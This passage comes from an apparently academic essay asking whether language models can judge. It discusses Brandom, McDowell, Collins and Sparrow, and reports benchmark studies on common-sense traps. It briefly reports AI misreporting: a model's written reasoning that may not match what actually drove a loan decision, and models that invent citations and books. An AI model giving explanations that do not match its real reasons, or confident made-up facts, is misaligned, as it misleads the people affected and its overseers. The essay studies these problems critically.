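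Muhammad next told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions made people more withdrawn and harmed their mental health. Claude acknowledged a "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said prohibition became "more defensible". But it kept using phrases like "if the data showed" and never said it had been wrong about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a reasonable speaker would revise her commitments without quite revising its own.

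This may be too harsh. There were no such studies, so a careful person would also have answered conditionally. And drink can give someone genuine comfort while it ruins his health, so Claude could keep the claim about comfort and give it less weight. Muhammad accepts that his test is narrow and his standard strict. A fairer test would give the model a real document that contradicts its claim, which it could then accept or dispute.

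Scorekeeping also requires a speaker to track what others are committed to. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true, because people who assert something also vouch that they believe it. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 200 of them to twelve models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The models generally treated them as making less sense than ordinary sentences but more sense than contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentences more often, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not.

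So the models can tell whether Robin is asserting something, but their grasp of why it matters was less consistent. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said one of Moore's sentences. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models judged that she would not say "It's safe, but I don't believe that" in this situation. Yet when told that she had said it, they included the same situation among those she might be in. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

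This is some evidence that the models keep score by a rule they have read about. But people who are able to stand by their word might also make inconsistent predictions about Robin, and the experiment doesn't show how a model treats its own claims.

### Where a model's norms might come from

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits language models well. It explains content by the norms for using language, so we can apply it without first deciding whether models have intentions. They find a source of norms in post-training, when people compare pairs of replies. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score, *r*. Its penalty for each pair is:

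−ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The penalty is about 0.13 if it scores the preferred reply two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred reply two points lower.

Training the language model towards high scores makes some replies better than others, but the formula records only which reply people preferred, not why. Ravi, by contrast, told Joan what was wrong with her timetable, and she could have argued back. Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, which gives up Brandom's aim of keeping claims answerable to the things they are about. They acknowledge significant tensions between his philosophy and the way models work.

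Schlangen distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A participant can appeal to a norm when challenged, and can also dispute it. In 1893, for example, a dispute over whether tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled that they were. Schlangen thought in 2022 that language systems could only conform. Models can now argue either side of the tomato case and ask what a user means by "vegetable", so they do much of what he thought was missing. But they still can't "suffer the consequences", as he put it, if the tax bill is wrong.

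The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a middle position, which Belshaw summarizes in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. Wolfendale compares a model's outputs to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who means it, yet we can understand it, doubt it and trace where it came from. He thinks we differ from current models because others can ask us for our reasons and reshape our views. The comparison works well for a sentence that someone has copied from a chatbot and passed around, but less well during the conversation, because a rumour can't answer questions about itself.

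Others think Brandom's own ideas leave more room for machines. He uses "sentience" for the awareness that animals have, and "sapience" for the conceptual understanding that lets people give and ask for reasons. Ryan Simonelli argues in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) that sapience is possible without sentience. Brandom's notion of a score gives this some support, since Joan would have the same commitments and entitlements whatever she felt about ferries. Sambrotta replies that language models lack both awareness and the standing to undertake commitments, so they would not be sapient even if sapience did not require sentience.

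### Which penalties could reach an AI system?

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when a thermometer malfunctions, we trust it less but don't expect it to change its behaviour. It is not sensitive to our feedback, and it has no interests that would make our disapproval matter to it. AI systems differ from the thermometer more in their sensitivity to feedback than in whether they have such interests.

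A model can respond to a user's correction immediately, but the correction seldom lasts beyond the conversation. Retraining lasts longer, but the retrained model may never have made the mistake itself, and developers can retrain it without giving it a reason to change. This is more like changing a person's habits while she sleeps than reprimanding her. If there is a fine, the system's owner pays it. Developers can also take away an agent's tools or shut it down, which protects other people but punishes the agent only if it has something to lose.

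For Brandom, a penalty doesn't have to hurt. Someone who breaks the rules of a practice can lose standing within it, as the boy who cried wolf did when the villagers stopped believing him. An AI system could lose standing in the same way. Suppose a hospital's monitoring agent raises too many false alarms, and the nurses decide that a human must confirm its warnings. Those warnings now carry less authority, though the agent could regain the nurses' trust by giving better reasons and a run of accurate warnings. The penalty would affect the agent's conduct if the agent tracked this loss of standing and became more careful as a result.

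Whether it would matter to the agent is another question. The boy wanted the villagers to save his sheep. The agent may aim to get help to patients, which it can't do if the nurses ignore it, but having an aim may fall short of caring in Helm's sense. A sceptic who thinks a commitment requires more than a change in conduct has to explain why. Remorse may be essential to some moral judgments, but Joan can be wrong about a ferry without feeling any.

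### When someone else answers

Schlangen concluded that organizations that deploy language systems must take responsibility for the commitments those systems appear to make. The law sometimes requires this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

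Users may also have to answer for what a model writes. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer named Lee whose brief cited "Matter of Bourguignon", a case that an AI system had invented. The court could sanction Lee because she was a member of the bar and had not done a lawyer's job of finding and reading the case. By filing the brief, she had still committed herself to the case's existence. Someone can therefore be answerable for a claim without having exercised any judgment about it.

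A person can also exercise judgment without being publicly responsible for the result. A law clerk may study a case for weeks and draft the opinion that a judge signs and answers for in public. Similarly, if a company or a user bears the consequences of an AI system's mistakes, that doesn't show that the system fails to judge. The clerk does have to answer the judge's questions about the draft, and this seems more important to whether she judged than who would bear the consequences if it were wrong.

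A stand-in can't easily take over that part. Suppose a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage on an AI system's recommendation, and she asks why. The bank can apologize, reconsider and pay compensation, and the developer can describe how it trained the system. But perhaps neither knows what led to the recommendation in her case. The system can produce an explanation, but as Zheng and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning may not be faithful to the computation that produced its answer. If the explanation mentions her short employment record but the recommendation actually depended on her postcode, Lucie can prove that she has worked in the same place for ten years and still not get the mortgage.

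## Growing up in a society: socialisation and tacit knowledge

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell argued that human beings start life as mere animals and become thinkers by growing up in a tradition, which gives them a second nature. A second nature consists of abilities that people have to learn but that then come naturally, as Welsh does to someone who grew up speaking it. For McDowell, the most important of these is the ability to respond to reasons. When a three-year-old says there is no milk and her father asks whether she looked behind the juice, he is teaching her what counts as a good reason. An experienced sailor who sees a dark patch of ruffled water takes it as a reason to expect a gust, without having to work it out.

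A language model had no childhood. Whether that matters on McDowell's view depends on whether he needs the upbringing itself or only its result.

Physics describes nature without referring to reasons, so a creature that responds to them can seem to stand partly outside nature. McDowell's main purpose was to answer this worry, and he did so by arguing that there is nothing supernatural about a child learning to talk and to think about what she is told. His answer requires only the causal claim that people do in fact come to respond to reasons by growing up.

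He went further and doubted that the idea of a creature born already responding to reasons even made clear sense. One ground for this doubt is that reasons belong to a tradition. Generations of people worked out what counts as good evidence of theft, for example, and no newborn could have done this alone. This shows that a thinker needs a connection to the tradition, but not that the thinker has to get it by growing up.

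Dreyfus challenged philosophers to explain how our conceptual abilities grow out of simpler ones that we share with infants and animals. According to *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* (Temple, 2017), McDowell rejected the challenge and thought that anyone who found it compelling had misunderstood his book. He was entitled to reject it, since he wanted to remove a puzzle, not write a theory of child development. But his view is then hard to use against the claim that machines can judge, because without an account of what upbringing contributes, we can't tell whether another process with the same result would leave anything out.

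### Intelligence that belongs to groups

The British sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years studying gravitational-wave physicists, gives a much more detailed account of what upbringing contributes. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) holds that human intelligence belongs to societies, not to individuals. Collins compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it. In an interview with BCS, a British professional body for computing, he argued that someone won't recognize a cricket bat unless her society has them, however good her brain is at recognizing shapes.

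Collins pictures a society as groups within groups, like the florets of a cauliflower. Nearly everyone shares a native language, a moral code and a sense of what is clean or dirty. Smaller groups, such as chemists or bricklayers, have ways of talking and acting of their own. People join these groups through socialisation, which he divides into three stages:

| Stage | Where it happens | What people acquire |
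| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | The family or local tribe | Spoken native language and moral concepts |
| Secondary | School | Written language and early technical concepts |
| Tertiary | Higher education or apprenticeship | The language and skills of a specialist group |

Much of what people acquire is tacit knowledge, which they show in practice but have not written down or cannot write down. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the early days of one type of pulsed laser. Scientists who worked only from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. Newcomers could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later explained it in terms of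 the lead's inductance, and anyone who could read could then learn it from the written explanation.

This kind of tacit knowledge can eventually reach a language model, but Collins thinks people can acquire another kind only by living in a group. A distinction he drew with Martin Kusch in 1998 helps to explain this second kind. Some actions, such as a salute, are fixed movements, so anything that copies the movement has copied the action, while others, such as a greeting, have to change with the setting. A cheerful "Lovely to see you!" suits a wedding but not a widow at her husband's funeral, and someone who greets a colleague in the same words every time they pass in the corridor will seem to be joking or unwell.

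The distinction explains why older programs did badly. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into fixed rules, which work well for salutes but poorly for greetings. Language models, however, can easily write one message for a bride and another for a widow. Collins accepts this, and thinks they succeed because they come much closer to socialisation than any earlier AI. But people have written about weddings and funerals so often that we can't tell from these cases how a model would manage in a setting nobody has described.

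### Socialised too late?

Collins argues that models start in the wrong place, because learning from the internet resembles joining a society most of the way through the secondary stage, without the years at home. He speculates that those years give a child her first idea of truth. Her parents call the rattle a rattle every time. If they called it "dummy" one day and "dog" the next, she would never learn to name things, and might never learn that there is a stable world to name. For Collins, telling the truth is also the first step towards moral understanding.

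A model has no small, trusted group to narrow its sources, so it learns from scientists, liars and conspiracy theorists together. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who gets the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks that she would not form a stable world either, and that being conscious would not make up for growing up without a family.

Collins describes post-training as retrospective socialisation, a late substitute for childhood in which the developers act as surrogate parents. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, an early version of GPT-4 outlined the steps, and OpenAI then trained it to refuse. OpenAI also paid workers in Kenya to label examples of toxic text. Collins worries about who chooses the values that models acquire this way, since at present it is mostly the owners of AI companies.

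The argument about naming is weaker than it looks, because people on the internet disagree about vaccines but hardly ever about which animals are dogs. Collins himself says that models write fluently because nearly all the people they learn from are fluent, and calling dogs "dogs" is part of being fluent. If consistent naming gives a child the idea of truth, pretraining should give a model something similar. Learning first from a small, trusted circle doesn't guarantee truth either, since a child who grows up in a cult also learns that way. Perhaps it matters more that the child's parents mind when she says something false, but that depends on their relationship with her, and a relationship like that could exist at any age.

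In 2026, Collins, Thorne and two colleagues extended the account by classifying 13 weaknesses in language models. Three concern a failure to reflect on what one knows, four concern dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports the group's view that children develop a "classroom sensibility", which includes knowing when the evidence is good enough and when to admit uncertainty. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

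ChatGPT does sometimes make things up. When Collins asked it who he was, it listed six of his books, but one did not seem to exist and two had titles adapted from other people's work. The lack of a childhood is one possible explanation, and the way models are trained is another. Pupils learn to guess if their exam gives marks for right answers and takes none off for wrong ones, and training that rewards answers more than admissions of ignorance could teach a model to do the same. In that case developers could reduce the guessing by changing the rewards. It is also hard to see why a lack of upbringing would cause simple technical mistakes.

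These arguments concern how the abilities needed for judgment are acquired. Collins allows that a machine which understood speech and recognized objects might one day grow up in a family, as researchers once tried to arrange for the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. He and Thorne decline to define intelligence, and they leave open whether models have human-like understanding. If a model acquired the same abilities another way, their account would not imply that it only seemed to judge.

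### The paper the physicists ignored

Scientists have far more to read than they have time for, so they constantly judge what to ignore. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their usual kind of detector, in which light travels through a vacuum. Its author was a physics professor at a university, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still chose not to study it further. Apart from a general point about training, which Collins added himself, the reasons came from the physicists:

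- Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something about the style was wrong.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had not come across this article, or anything similar by him.
- He had little record of scientific achievement.
- The journal and the paper relied on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

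Collins and Thorne argue that almost all of these criteria are tacit and that physicists absorb them through small-group conversations that models cannot access. A model might derive similar criteria from statistics about published text, but Collins and Thorne think that relying on those statistics would exclude every new idea. The physicists knew that their criteria have exceptions. One mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein", and physicists had once listened to Joe Weber's surprising claims about his own detectors.

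Several of the reasons are less tacit than this suggests. A model that can search the literature can check what the author has published and who cites him. Not having heard of a journal is a good reason only for someone who would have heard of it if it mattered, such as a physicist with thirty years of reading but not a first-year student, and a model has learned from more journals than either of them. The sense of style is harder to replace, and so is the judgment of how much self-citation is too much. Collins and Thorne do not report giving the fringe paper to a model, so their study shows how physicists decide but not whether a model would decide worse.

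### What talk can replace

Collins never built a gravitational-wave detector, but after years of conversation with people who did, he could talk about the subject as they do. Baum (2020) reports in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* that Collins passed a version of Turing's test in which gravitational-wave physicists could not distinguish him from one of their own. Collins calls this ability to talk as a group's members do interactional expertise. In his view "language contains practice", at least in some senses, so thorough immersion in a group's talk can largely replace doing what the group does.

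This is a large concession, because models are best at language. If a sociologist can learn to speak as a physicist without touching the equipment, a model's lack of hands is no great obstacle to learning the same thing. Collins still objects that he learned from the right people's conversation, while models learn from public text. He and Thorne add that a model placed among the physicists would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They admit that Collins lacks one too, and that his ability to make the physicists' judgments is therefore incomplete. This seems right, since passing for a physicist is a different ability from deciding which papers are worth a month's work.

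Models may yet gain access to the conversation they are missing. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of talk, and a laboratory could also record its meetings and give a model the transcripts. Collins and Thorne expect models to use speech before long, but they worry that speech collected from everywhere would lack the boundaries that experts keep around their own discussions. A laboratory that used only its own meetings would supply such a boundary.

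Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, reviewed Collins's earlier book *Artifictional Intelligence*, in which Collins argued that AI must take part in human society to master language. Baum welcomed the sociology but complained that Collins said little about AI techniques other than deep learning, paid too little attention to ethics, and treated language as more important than abilities such as common sense. Baum also recalled a survey of experts on artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). Most of them thought that an AI could do without a real or virtual robot body, and that a text or voice connection would probably be enough.

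Later results have supported those experts on language. In the BCS interview, Collins suggested asking Google Translate to put "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too small" into French. The translation made "it" refer to the trophy, which he thought showed that the machine did not grasp the situation. As section 2 noted, language models have since overcome tests built from such sentences, although they did not grow up in a family. Baum, who had thought Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master language, was also mistaken.

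### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne think that models improve mainly because people write more down. Their main example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is in one of three boxes, and a goat is in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. The chance that the car is in A is still 1/3, so the chance that it is in B is 2/3, and she should switch.

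In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, language models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed Fraser's example online, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

Collins and Thorne therefore invented a version that nobody had discussed, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In late April 2025 they put it to 20 AI systems, including ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3. All 20 recommended switching to B. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Collins and Thorne also received 14 replies from people and kept ten, all of which raised this possibility.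 A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, because the chance of a goat is 2/3 there and only 1/3 in B. One person wanted to switch to C, where the goat was already in view, which is better still if the host allows it.

The comparison is not quite fair to the models. Collins and Thorne rejected two human replies that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. One of the rejected replies was just "yes", which was also the models' answer. The people had also just heard an explanation of the ordinary puzzle, so they may have guessed that the apocalypse had been added for a reason. Half of the 20 systems came from OpenAI and Google, so the panel is less varied than it sounds. Still, at least ten of the 14 people took into account what the contestant would want, and none of the models did. The question doesn't say what she wants, so a good adviser would have asked.

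### Do newer models still differ?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer models, but a similar question became famous in February 2026. A Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

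A model might get this question right just because it always recommends driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested ten models on 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each pair, an unstated fact rules out the tempting answer, and in the other a small change removes the obstacle. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. They scored each model as follows:

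*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the more cautious action, such as driving, when the obstacle applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses that action when the obstacle is gone. A model that always chooses driving scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives the results for people and for the July 2026 versions of four of the models.

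| | Cautious when the obstacle applies | Cautious when it is gone | *S* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models scored below the raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, because their answers also determined which questions went into the test. The models did worst on questions where some object had to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

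The gap in average scores between models and people has closed on another test, SimpleBench, which has over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine people. A more recent summary by Tabbit lists Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. The newest models do about as well as people on many questions of this type, though the car-wash results suggest that some odd gaps remained in mid-2026.

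### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Models often seem to know what every child knows but fail to use it, which we might not expect if these failures came from a lack of socialisation. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with added numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a model fail. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem in 44% of the requests and went ahead with the plan anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such cases and removed the misleading task, the models could often produce the relevant common sense.

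Collins and Thorne discuss a related failure, which they call overshadowing. Someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. It answered 50%, as if this were the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's famous puzzle, in which the cat is alive when it goes into the box. Collins and Thorne accept that the apocalypse results could have the same explanation. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah, and nobody attributes this mistake to their upbringing.

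Collins could answer that a good upbringing teaches people which of the things they know matter in a given situation. On this view, a model that knows cars have to be at the car wash and still says "walk" lacks what socialisation provides. The problem is hard to fix by instruction, which gives this view some support. Wu and colleagues report that short prompts helped a great deal. But Li and colleagues, who also checked the cases without an obstacle, found a clear improvement in only one of their 12 main combinations of prompt and model. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success, it became more likely to act on obstacles that were not there. Kant would have expected this difficulty, because an instruction to look for what matters still leaves someone to decide what does.

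Even so, the sense of what matters may not have to come from growing up. Models have become better at such questions over two years without going through a childhood.

### What would count against the explanation?

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because people would discuss it or developers would insert the answer. The puzzle is therefore a poor test of their view from now on, since they can attribute a failure to lack of socialisation and a success to an answer borrowed from socialised people. Collins faced a similar difficulty when a referee objected that a later version of ChatGPT no longer invented books for him. He replied that if someone really had solved the problem, his paper would still be valuable for drawing attention to how they had done it. That is reasonable, but Collins would then need to specify which solutions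 would prove his account wrong.

A better test would use a steady supply of new puzzles. Researchers could keep each one private, give it once to a panel of people and once to the latest models, and then discard it. Collins and Thorne should expect the models to keep doing worse than people on the new puzzles, however much they improve on old ones. If the gap closed, written discussion of the new puzzles could not be the reason.

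There is already some evidence of this kind. Collins told ChatGPT that the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. It handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne admit they don't know how. The 100 pairs in the car-wash study were also new when the models were first given them, although many people have written about the ordinary facts behind them. And by late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures whose proofs nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne could treat these proofs as an exception, because they accept that machines may contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematical proof may well qualify, but they would have to say in advance which fields do. Otherwise, they could call any field hypernormal after a machine succeeded in it.

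They have also begun a test that could count against their view. In April 2025 they asked several models whether vaccines cause autism, and all answered no. They plan to keep asking, because the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had announced a large research effort on the causes of autism, which may change the balance of published work. If models only follow that balance, many poor papers should shift their answers, whereas a trained epidemiologist would look at how the studies were done. Vaccines are an awkward topic, since developers may set the answer by hand. A less famous question would be a better test, especially if a model found the flaw in a new paper before any human critic had written about it.

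## Moral judgment and the life of the one who judges

If a model found a flaw in a vaccine study, epidemiologists could check it for themselves, so the model's lack of a personal history wouldn't matter. Moral questions may be different. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that moral judgment depends on who is judging, and on the life that person has led, in a way that science does not. He takes the idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, his former teacher.

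### Adam and the app

Sparrow imagines that Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will most likely live for another ten years, though not as well as before. Zack is a philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and can't decide what to do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that reproduces very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night, sure that he did the right thing.

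Brian and Charles also take advice. Brian struggles with compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost him. Charles has a car that makes a funny noise, and he acts on a garage engineer's diagnosis. Neither seems shallow in the way Adam does. If the advice turns out to be wrong, each can console himself that he chose sensibly on the information he had. Adam will not have that comfort, and any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, not the app's calculations.

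Sparrow explains that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, because whatever is relevant to the answer for one person is relevant for everyone, but no one else can settle Adam's dilemma for him. Adam can't make a choice right by approving of it, but his character and history affect how well he is deciding and, to some extent, what he is deciding. Gaita would say that if Adam keeps his father alive out of sentimentality, the sentimentality is itself what is wrong with the decision, whereas a tired accountant's tiredness only causes the wrong total.

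The comparison shows that Adam reasons badly, but it doesn't yet show anything about machines, because he would be just as shallow if he had telephoned ten human ethicists and counted their votes. Sparrow still needs a reason why a machine can't do what a good human adviser does.

### What gives moral advice its weight

Sparrow agrees that people in Adam's position should often ask for advice. Doctors can tell Adam how well his father is likely to live, and anyone who has studied some philosophy can explain expected utility to him. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. Suppose a neighbour who once ended her own mother's treatment tells Adam, "You'll go on talking to him either way." He has reason to listen to her, though the same sentence would be banal on a tea towel. Gaita describes such people as having something to say. He writes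 that Socrates wanted his partners in conversation to speak "out of what they had made of themselves", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Gaita (5)*.

According to Sparrow, a machine can't speak in this way. It has not led a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it has no face or body from which we could tell whether it is serious or glib. Since nothing would distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, he concludes that neither word applies, and that a machine can give moral advice only as a book can.

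He draws two conclusions about machines, and they need different premises.

| | Machines have no moral authority as advisers | Machines make no moral judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is necessary | A life that gives the advice weight, and the ability to stand behind one's words | A decision that is one's own, so that one could feel remorse for it |
| What machines lack | Such a life, and an expressive face and body | The possibility of remorse, which Sparrow also ties to an expressive face and body |

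The premise about the adviser's life supports only the conclusion about authority. A nineteen-year-old who has never lost anyone might think hard about Adam's father and reach the right answer. She would have made a moral judgment, though Adam would have little reason to take her word for it.

It is not obvious how much even authority depends on the life itself. Suppose Adam learns that his neighbour invented the story about her mother. Her advice then loses much of its weight, as Sparrow would expect, although the words are the same. But if her remark helped Adam notice something he can now see for himself, he needn't give that up. Her supposed past was a reason to trust her before he could see it. To that extent, a life is evidence of understanding, and other evidence might serve the same purpose.

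### An assistant that knows Adam

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story. Her Adam has long had an AI companion, Hal, which has observed him so closely that it can predict most of his choices, including moral ones. When Adam has to decide quickly about his father, he freezes. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He concludes that he is the person who knew his father best, then asks who knows him best. Hal offers to help, and advises him based on Adam's values and history and his father's values. Adam accepts that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with the result.

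Gogoshin expects that we won't criticize this Adam, and she seems right. He takes the decision seriously and doesn't pretend that Hal made it for him. But Hal's advice is worth having largely because of Hal's past with Adam. The case therefore suggests that a history of long acquaintance can be enough without bereavement, not that history is irrelevant.

It also doesn't show that Hal makes a moral judgment, because Hal only predicts what a man with Adam's values would choose. If Adam has always given in to his father too easily, Hal will probably advise him to give in again. Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own.

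Gogoshin also has an answer to the point about tea towels. She might see a moral message on one, know nothing about who put it there except that they probably wanted to sell tea towels, and still decide after some thought to apply it in her own relationships. This answers the claim about authority well, because it shows that people can assess a moral consideration on its merits, whatever its source. It doesn't help show that machines judge, because Gogoshin does the judging in this example when she thinks about the message.

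She also suggests that knowing what is right is a smaller problem than doing it. People mostly go wrong through weakness of will, selfishness or inattention, and a machine may be more likely than a person to follow its own advice. If so, machines could behave better than we do. But behaving well may not require moral judgment, since few people think a well-behaved guide dog has judged that it ought to behave that way.

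### Remorse and the face

Sparrow's case against machine judgment depends mainly on remorse. Gaita sees remorse as part of understanding a wrong, not just an unpleasant feeling afterwards. *Gaita (5)* quotes his view that we understand what makes an obligation moral partly through our sense of what it means to wrong someone, and that this sense is nowhere "more sober than in lucid remorse". A driver who has killed a child and feels only annoyance with the police has not understood what he did. Perhaps a being that could never feel remorse would miss something about every moral question.

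The example of the driver doesn't quite establish this. In people, a lack of remorse is a sign that they have failed to understand, but another kind of being might understand and still feel no remorse. Gogoshin suggests that a being might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without the capacity for remorse. The blog post *Gaita (5)* complains that Gaita calls opposing views "not serious" where his arguments run out, and someone who disagrees with him about remorse is owed an argument.

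*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) says that the claim about machines and remorse concerns how the concept works, not what engineers have built so far. We tell whether a wrongdoer feels remorse or only irritation from his face and tone of voice. Sparrow and Flenady think this difference has no content where nobody could detect it even in principle. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this argument is controversial, because it makes moral agency depend on having a certain sort of body.

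People can also recognize remorse in writing. Suppose a woman who can move only one eyelid uses it to spell out a letter to the sister she once cheated. The sister may well be able to tell whether she is sorry or just wants a visitor. Sparrow could reply that the sister knows the writer's face, and that a model's apology is worse evidence because the model learned from so many other people's apologies. Both points are fair, but they are reasons why it is hard to tell whether a machine feels remorse. To conclude that there is no difference to detect, he needs the further premise that a difference in feeling must be one that a face or body could show, which his opponents will deny.

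Sparrow says that to change his mind, a machine would have to establish itself as a moral reality for us, through its bodily expressions and its place in our daily lives. But he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. If anything capable of remorse stops counting as a machine, then "machines cannot feel remorse" is true by definition and doesn't limit what engineers can build.

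### Does a moral judge have to have felt pain?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, also denies that machines can be moral agents, but her reason is that they feel nothing. She imagines a moral zombie, which behaves just like a person but has no experiences. It might give to charity or betray its friends. In one example, a woman asks it to stop standing on her foot because her foot hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain.

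Véliz requires much less of a past than Sparrow does. She accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour, so general experience of pain and pleasure is enough. A being that could feel might gain that experience in an afternoon, without an upbringing or a community.

Véliz also argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency, and cites psychopaths as evidence. Some of them are highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they show no real remorse or guilt. However, psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so they must lack something other than sentience. They fit Gaita's emphasis on remorse better than they fit Véliz's account. They may also make moral judgments. A psychopath who knows that fraud is wrong, and can tell which of his schemes are fraudulent, may have judged correctly and simply not care. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking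 that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. That is a reason to expect the psychopath to behave badly, but he could still believe that fraud is wrong.

Some of Véliz's other points suited the software of 2021 better than language models. She wrote that no one can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a program instructed not to make people cry would need an exception for vaccinating children. Language models now change their recommendations when users raise new considerations, and they don't need a special rule about vaccinations. This doesn't answer the zombie argument, since a zombie would pass any test of behaviour. Véliz also worries that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to assign responsibility carefully, but it isn't evidence about what algorithms can do.

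In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks proposes a requirement for moral judgment that doesn't include having a past. To judge morally, he says, is to step back from what one is inclined to do and ask whether it would be good, where the answer can affect what one does. A system that only maximizes a fixed reward can't step back from its goal in this way. Even a machine that knew exactly what people wanted should be able to ask whether it would be right to give it to them, since people have wanted terrible things. Sparks thinks nobody yet knows how to build a machine that can do this, but he sees no reason to think it impossible. On his view, the problem with Adam's app was that it could not ask whether the experts were right, not that it had no father of its own.

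### Should those who judge be liable to judgment?

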